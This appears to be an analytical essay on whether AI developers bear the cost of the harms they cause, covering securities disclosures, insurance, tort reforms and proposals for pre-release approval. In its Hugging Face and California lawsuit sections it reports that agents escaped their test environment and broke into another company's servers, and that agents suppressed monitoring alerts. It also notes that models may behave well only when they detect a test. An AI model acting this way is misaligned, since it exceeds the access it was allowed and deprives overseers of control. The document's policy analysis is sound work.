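American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Because companies can be liable for misleading statements, these disclosures ought to be more reliable than advertising. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by 2025. Reputational damage is the AI risk they mention most often, according to the National Law Review.

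Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used Claude models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what a company had disclosed beforehand with its next regular filing:

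| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Two incidents in November 2024 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the gap. Alphabet had already warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But it had disclosed nothing comparable when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and it added no such disclosure afterwards.

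When a company discloses many risks, some of its incidents will match an earlier disclosure by chance. To estimate how many, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. By chance, 29% of the social system harms would have matched an earlier disclosure, but only 1% did.

The definition of a material risk probably explains much of this. A customer harmed by a faulty product can leave or sue, which costs the company money. Damage to public debate is spread over everybody, so hardly anyone has a claim, and a reasonable investor can ignore it. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $50 million settlement is 10% of the value of a $500 million startup, but only 0.0025% of that of a $2 trillion company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72.

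Disclosure has improved quickly for some harms. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, but for social system harms it barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Some of the improvement may be boilerplate. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample depended on a sentence about the company's AI in general, so a vague warning could count as disclosure of a specific injury. Companies also turned to boilerplate after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011. They began to list cybersecurity risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the lists became worse at predicting breaches.

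Matching by type of risk is therefore lenient toward companies, and a stricter comparison would have found less disclosure. Looser comparisons found more, but 42% of incidents still had no match with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and 26% had none even when a warning about any AI harm counted. A missing disclosure doesn't show that a company broke the law or escaped the cost. Allmendinger and colleagues had no data on costs, so some companies may have faced material risks and not disclosed them.

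After an incident, companies revised a risk warning to reflect it in only 1% of cases and reported it themselves in fewer than 2%. They are more forthcoming with good news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings, which companies use to announce significant events between regular reports, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive.

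Investors seem to notice the warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Tianqi Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may already have allowed for the cost, or the companies that disclose most may be large ones, for which a single incident hardly matters.

The filings also leave out some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not file with the regulator during the period, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

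### Insurers

Insurers began excluding asbestos from new liability policies more than a decade after its use had peaked, but they are trying to limit their exposure to AI while its use is still growing. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues urged governments in *Frontier AI Auditing* to decide quickly whether to approve insurers' requests for exclusions.

An insurance exclusion encourages a company to take care only if the company expects to lose in court and has the money to pay damages. Otherwise, the exclusion changes little for the company and may leave victims without compensation.

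Insurers that want to sell cover have trouble telling safe developers from dangerous ones, because developers keep many details of their testing and safeguards private. Suppose one developer will cause an average of $10 million in insured claims a year and another $50 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each about $30 million, ignoring its own costs, so the safer developer gets no discount for being safer. That developer may decide to go without insurance, and the insurer then has to charge the other one $50 million. This is Akerlof's used-car problem with the roles reversed, because the seller can't judge the buyer.

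Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine developers' private records, which would give insurers something to base premiums on. Several of the contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a professional interest in the idea. But insurers do need another basis for premiums, because they can't yet rely on claims history.

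### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of whether an AI harm can cost its developer money, because it was sudden, public and easy to trace. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents coordinated the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

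OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and within four months California had investigated and sued. Asbestos workers, by comparison, waited decades for their first important court victory.

Customers had less reason to react than the state did. Hugging Face was an outsider, like DuPont's neighbors, and studies of pollution have found that companies lose little business for harming outsiders. The break-in could still worry customers who let OpenAI's agents work on their own systems, since an agent that ignores limits in a test might ignore them elsewhere. Revenue figures after July can't show whether customers left over the break-in, because revenue also depends on prices, rival models and the growth of the whole market. Better evidence would come from customers who cancelled and explained why, or from comparing customers who use agents with those who only use the chatbot.

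### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous, then testing them in an environment with exploitable flaws. The company allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers. The state describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

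An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other labs is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but a weaker defense. The asbestos manufacturers in *Borel* had all neglected the same tests, and the court did not excuse them on that basis. The California case is weeks old, and its claims are still allegations.

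Part of the suit relies on public nuisance, a legal doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. This could help with diffuse harms, because the state sues on behalf of the public and does not have to trace an injury to each victim. In the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments, which is very close to asking the court to price the risk.

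It's unclear how large a penalty based on profits would be. An experimental model earns nothing directly, so a court that counted only profits from the test might find none. If the court also counted sales of later products that benefited from the research, the sum could be very large. Either way, the penalty wouldn't necessarily match the damage at Hugging Face, or the damage a similar attack on a hospital might cause.

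Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It later published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. VandeHei and Allen had predicted that such candor would create legal risk, but Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency, so secrecy is a legal risk too.

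Other states have jointly asked OpenAI for information about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The eight states that sued the company in October over its safety claims also cited the break-in, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). People who say that chatbots injured them or their relatives are also suing, and more than 20 cases were pending against OpenAI in June (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

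### Suing before a catastrophe

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued over a much larger danger. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Public Citizen filed it with the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The plaintiffs want to stop the five companies from developing advanced systems that they believe spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

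If the plaintiffs won, the court would correct the danger without putting a price on it. Such a suit has to come before the catastrophe, because there might be no court left to hear it afterwards. But courts generally expect plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard for a catastrophe that may never happen. Every challenge to the American asbestos ban failed a week later because nobody had properly shown a right to sue.

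### Which AI harms carry a price?

The evidence supports a rough ranking:

| Harm | Does the company bear the cost? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Often | Customers notice and can leave |
| Privacy violations and discrimination | Sometimes | Victims can sue, if they find out |
| Scams and other misuse | Rarely | Victims are outsiders, and often nobody can identify the company |
| Damage to public debate | Almost never | Hardly anyone has a claim |
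| Misalignment | Perhaps, after a visible incident | States have sued over the break-in, but no court has set a penalty |

A privacy lawsuit can change a product. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois. The settlement may not have been the only reason, but it showed Meta how much the technology could cost.

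Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 3,828 involved malicious use, and the records for 45% of those listed no company that had supplied or deployed the AI. A scam victim who can't name the developer can't sue it, so investors have no reason to worry about a claim.

The price of misalignment depends heavily on whether someone detects it. California could sue over the break-in because Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI. If victims detected only one in five such intrusions, a court would have to charge five times the damage in each detected case to make up for the undetected ones.

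## What makes hidden harms costly sooner, and would it work for AI?

Charging a developer five times the damage, to make up for intrusions nobody detects, would also mean it saves five times as much by hiding them. Suppose a company expects a $100 million penalty and can cut its chance of getting caught from 30% to 10% by keeping no records. Keeping no records saves it $20 million on average. If the penalty rises to $500 million, the saving rises to $100 million. Shapira and Zingales raise this objection to simply increasing penalties, and DuPont's behavior fits it. When DuPont realized in the early 1990s how much legal trouble PFOA might bring, it kept polluting and had a lawyer run workshops on what employees should not put in writing.

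Reforms that shorten the wait or make claims easier to prove are less likely to backfire in this way, though lawmakers and judges designed most of them for drugs, chemicals and machines.

### Deadlines and interest

A discovery rule starts the time limit for suing when the injured person learns of the injury, or reasonably should have. It would have saved the claims of asbestos workers whose time to sue ran out before they fell ill. The US Supreme Court took this approach in a railroad worker's silicosis case in 1949, and most states now apply some version of it to slow diseases. Many states also set an outer limit that runs from the date of sale, even if the victim doesn't yet know of the injury.

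The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets two deadlines for suing. An injured person has three years from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue within ten. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date.

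Even a 25-year limit is short for asbestos. Under this rule, Clarence Borel, who installed insulation from 1936 to 1969, could have claimed only for asbestos sold from about 1944 onward.

For AI, the kinds of damage the directive covers matter more than its deadlines. The directive defines software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that one of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Victims have to prove a defect, but not carelessness. A developer is also liable if it makes a product unsafe with an update, or fails to supply an update needed for safety.

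But only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so someone made ill by a chatbot could sue. Hugging Face could not use the directive to claim for the break-in, and a worker could not use it to claim for a job lost to AI. Developers therefore still pay almost as little for slow social harms as they did before.

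Two exceptions also favor developers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove that defense for some products. A company whose misaligned model had passed every known test would probably raise this defense.

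A later deadline keeps a claim alive but doesn't make a distant penalty any more frightening. Interest on damages can do that. Suppose a product does $100 million of harm today, the company pays 25 years later, and the interest rate is 8%:

| Interest added to the damages | Company pays in year 25 | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $15 million |
| 8% simple interest | $300 million | $44 million |
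| 8% compound interest | $685 million | $100 million |

Compound interest on damages removes the whole benefit of delay. But according to Shapira and Zingales, most US states cap the rate, and most courts award only simple interest, if any. The state law in the PFOA trials required plaintiffs to show that they had wanted to settle all along and that DuPont had never considered settling. Shapira and Zingales would relax such conditions and compound the interest, perhaps at the company's borrowing rate.

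Interest from the date of injury covers the years a company spends concealing the harm and fighting in court, but not the 30 years an asbestos fibre may take to cause a cancer. It would work only partly for an AI company that is growing fast and whose investors demand high returns. If they demand 20% a year, a $100 million bill due in five years is equivalent to paying $40 million today, and adding compound interest at 8% raises that to only $59 million.

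### Dividing the bill when nobody can trace the injury

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court considered DES, a synthetic hormone that clearly caused harm. Doctors had prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later, and by then few could show which company had made their mothers' pills. About 200 companies had sold DES, all using the same formula.

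The court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company then had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In a hypothetical case with damages of $1 million per victim, the division looks like this:

| Company | Market share | Pays on each claim | Pays on 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
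| A | 40% | $400,000 | $400 million |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $250 million |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | $150 million |
| Others, not in court | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |

Company A pays part of the damages for many injuries it did not cause. But it probably caused about 400 of the 1,000 injuries, so it pays about as much in total as it would have if every victim had kept the bottle and could identify the manufacturer. Each victim collects only $800,000, because the court later ruled that the companies it can reach don't have to cover the 20% share of those it can't.

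Market share liability depends on products being interchangeable. Courts have mostly refused to use it for asbestos because some fibres are much more dangerous than others, and AI models differ at least as much. Suppose developer A has 80% of the market and its agents cause damage in 1% of risky tasks, while developer B has 20% and its agents cause damage in 50%. B is responsible for about 93% of the damage but would pay for only 20% of it. A court could weight each share by independent test results, but only if the tests predicted how the models behaved in real use. If a developer has kept logs, a court won't need to guess whose agent caused the damage.

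*Sindell* also doesn't help when the doubt is over whether any product caused the injury. A court could instead award each patient a fraction of their loss. In Shavell's example of a factory that adds 40 cases of a disease to the usual 100, each of the 140 patients would get 29% of their loss, and the factory would pay for 40 cases. This gives the factory the right incentive, but undercompensates the people the factory injured and pays 100 people it never hurt. Courts have rarely been willing to do this.

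The European Union has instead shifted part of the burden of proof. Under the directive, a court presumes that a defect caused an injury if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. A company can rebut any of these presumptions.

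Presumptions matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it was for Vioxx. They are less useful when AI accounts for only a third of some kind of injury, because the developer could cite that statistic in its defense. The directive does help some victims of misuse, because a company whose defective product contributes to an injury can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party who also contributed. But a victim would still have to show that the model was defective, and the directive doesn't cover money lost to a scam.

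### Getting the evidence out

Merck could cancel its planned study of Vioxx's heart risk because nobody had the power to require one. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. The same law required companies to register most clinical trials in a public database and post the results. Many have posted them late, but the database now at least shows which trials are missing results.

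The power to order a study would transfer well to AI. A regulator that suspected a fault could require a specific test, with access to the unreleased model and its logs. Registration would transfer less well. A drug company can't easily hide a trial with 8,000 patients and their doctors, but an AI developer can test a model privately in an afternoon and then register only the evaluations it expects to pass.

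The European directive deals with concealment once a case has begun. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The judge in the DuPont litigation similarly ruled that the jury could assume evidence destroyed by the company's leading PFOA toxicologist was unfavorable to DuPont. But the directive covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and an AI company that never kept logs has none to disclose. A separate duty to keep records would solve this problem.

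Employees can reveal a harm much earlier than a court can, as a 3M employee did by reporting concerns about PFOA. Nobody at DuPont did the same, and one employee there later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

Shapira and Zingales therefore propose paying people who report pollution. American law already gives whistleblowers a share, usually at least 15%, of the money the government recovers from fraud. Shapira and Zingales think a DuPont employee would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. That is plausible, but 15% of the $16.5 million DuPont paid the EPA would have been only about $2.5 million, and it would have come more than 20 years after the 1984 meeting. A reward large enough to work would require much larger public penalties or a share of the victims' damages.

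Some AI employees already voice concerns without a reward. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite a colleague's report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. California's SB 53 (2025) protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Rewards might still bring out specific evidence, which regulators can act on more easily than a general worry. But many AI employees hold company shares that may be worth more than any reward, and they can't report a fault that the model has hidden from everyone.

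A plaintiff can get more money by agreeing to a secret settlement, which keeps the evidence from other people with the same injury. Shapira and Zingales suggest a levy on confidential settlements, with exemptions for genuine privacy. The usual counterargument is that a company already pays a high price for secrecy, which deters it just as well. They reply that this works only if the plaintiff knows how many other claims the company fears, which is unlikely when the harm is latent.

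But a levy would have to be very high to deter secrecy. A 20% levy on a $50 million settlement would cost $10 million, and a company that expects publicity to bring $500 million in further claims would willingly pay that. Forbidding secrecy about continuing dangers would be more effective. This matters for AI because a fault in one model may affect millions of users, so disclosing the facts behind one family's claim could alert many others to the danger.

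Corporate law also gives directors a reason to ask about dangers. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents, and Delaware courts have since treated missing records on a company's most critical risks as evidence against its directors. An AI company's directors would struggle to argue that losing control of a model was a minor risk. But Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to records in 2025, and Shapira and Zingales are unsure whether the stricter approach will last.

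### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

None of these reforms can make a company pay for more damage than its assets can cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes that courts charge for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related failure injures someone.

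Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 5% chance of first causing a smaller accident of the same kind that does $10 million of damage. To charge the developer for the expected loss from the catastrophe, a court would have to add $20 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion.

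The risk of a catastrophe is hard to prove. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says juries should ask what risk a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. Expert witnesses would help them choose a figure, but experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk. If one puts the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.001% and another at 1%, the punitive damages in the example could range from $200 million to $200 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are 2,000 times as large.

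A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A chatbot that libels somebody would add little to the damages, since a developer can stop libel without making its models much safer in other ways. The break-in at Hugging Face would add far more, because agents that escape from a test might one day do so with worse consequences.

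Even with that adjustment, the proposal would give a company a $20 billion incentive to conceal a near miss. It would probably work best for accidents that outsiders can detect on their own, as Hugging Face did.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

A $20 billion award means little to a company that can't pay it. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines a version of Weil's framework that adds compulsory insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't deploy the model. Insurers, with their own money at stake, would therefore have to judge the model's safety before anyone got hurt.

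Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large American reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the other reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

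The shared layer gives every operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar pool could encourage AI developers to share what they know about accidents and to press careless rivals to improve. But the cap also protects the nuclear industry from the cost of its worst accidents, which Weil wants companies to pay. If five AI developers each promised $10 billion, their pool would cover 0.5% of a $10 trillion disaster.

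Insurers can cover many houses against fire because the fires are unrelated and only a few happen each year, but one flaw in a popular AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. No insurer could survive a true catastrophe, so insurers too would ignore losses beyond their own capital when setting premiums. Punitive damages for near misses might correct that, though many states don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

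Heavy liability might also keep useful products off the market, as it did with Bendectin. AI could produce medical discoveries that benefit people who never pay the developer. If a company has to pay for all the harm it does to outsiders but collects only part of the benefit, it may stop development too soon. Small companies would be most affected, since their insurance premiums might exceed their revenue. This objection is strongest for ordinary products with modest risks, and much weaker for a model that nobody will insure because its own developer can't rule out a disaster.

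Weil also wants strict liability, under which developers pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the usual standard of negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

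The choice between negligence and strict liability matters because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe. A developer could follow the best current practice, cause a disaster and still not be negligent. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to improve on that practice or wait for better methods.

### Suing before anyone is hurt

All these kinds of liability require a victim. The European directive gives rights only to people who have already suffered damage, and Weil's punitive damages require an injury, however small. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't seek damages based only on a risk of future harm. They have a better chance if they ask the court to stop dangerous conduct, but the danger to them must still be concrete and imminent. California's suit over the break-in may therefore get further than the nonprofits' suit against advanced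 AI development.

Claims for medical monitoring, like the one against DuPont in West Virginia, are a partial exception. Shapira and Zingales want courts to go further and order companies to pay for independent research into the risks they create. A court could similarly make an AI company fund outside tests, which would directly address the lack of knowledge about risks. But the court would still need a first incident to justify the order.

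### Approval before release

A regulator can act without a victim. That is the main argument for requiring approval before a developer releases a powerful model, or even before it trains one. At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It would have five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
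2. Developers test their models, and outsiders audit the results.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human control.
5. The government can slow the most advanced development.

VandeHei and Allen report that the government could block training or releases, and that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

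Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, and Anthropic's experience shows why a careful company would want one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve its successors. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose.

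David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, would rely on liability instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they wanted to. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them, and that they should stop asking for an approval process that supersedes liability. Responding to the November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture", saying that large companies can absorb its fixed costs but small ones can't.

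The complaint about costs is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a startup with $50 million spends 40%. A law that covered only frontier developers would spare most startups. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Sacks's claim that liability is enough is much harder to defend. Liability took decades to reach the asbestos companies and did little to stop leaded gasoline, and plaintiffs can't collect from a company that a catastrophe has destroyed. Amodei's plan also wouldn't replace liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that complying with the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece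 of AI Governance*, gives liability a larger role than Amodei does, partly because it makes the company that creates a risk pay for it. Otherwise, a regulator would have to work out which precautions are worth taking, though it usually knows less than the developer.

Federal regulators approved both Vioxx and the 737 MAX, relying heavily on what the companies chose to test and disclose. Evaluators inside AI companies are meant to reduce that reliance. Their independence will matter a great deal, and Sacks has already questioned whether METR is independent. Even independent evaluators may approve a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

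Regulators could ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would be hard to undo. For chemicals, Shapira and Zingales would require proof of safety before companies sell a substance that persists in the environment, and would allow more freedom with substances that break down. By this reasoning, a developer should need much better evidence of safety to publish a model for download than to offer the same model through a website, where the developer can still turn it off.
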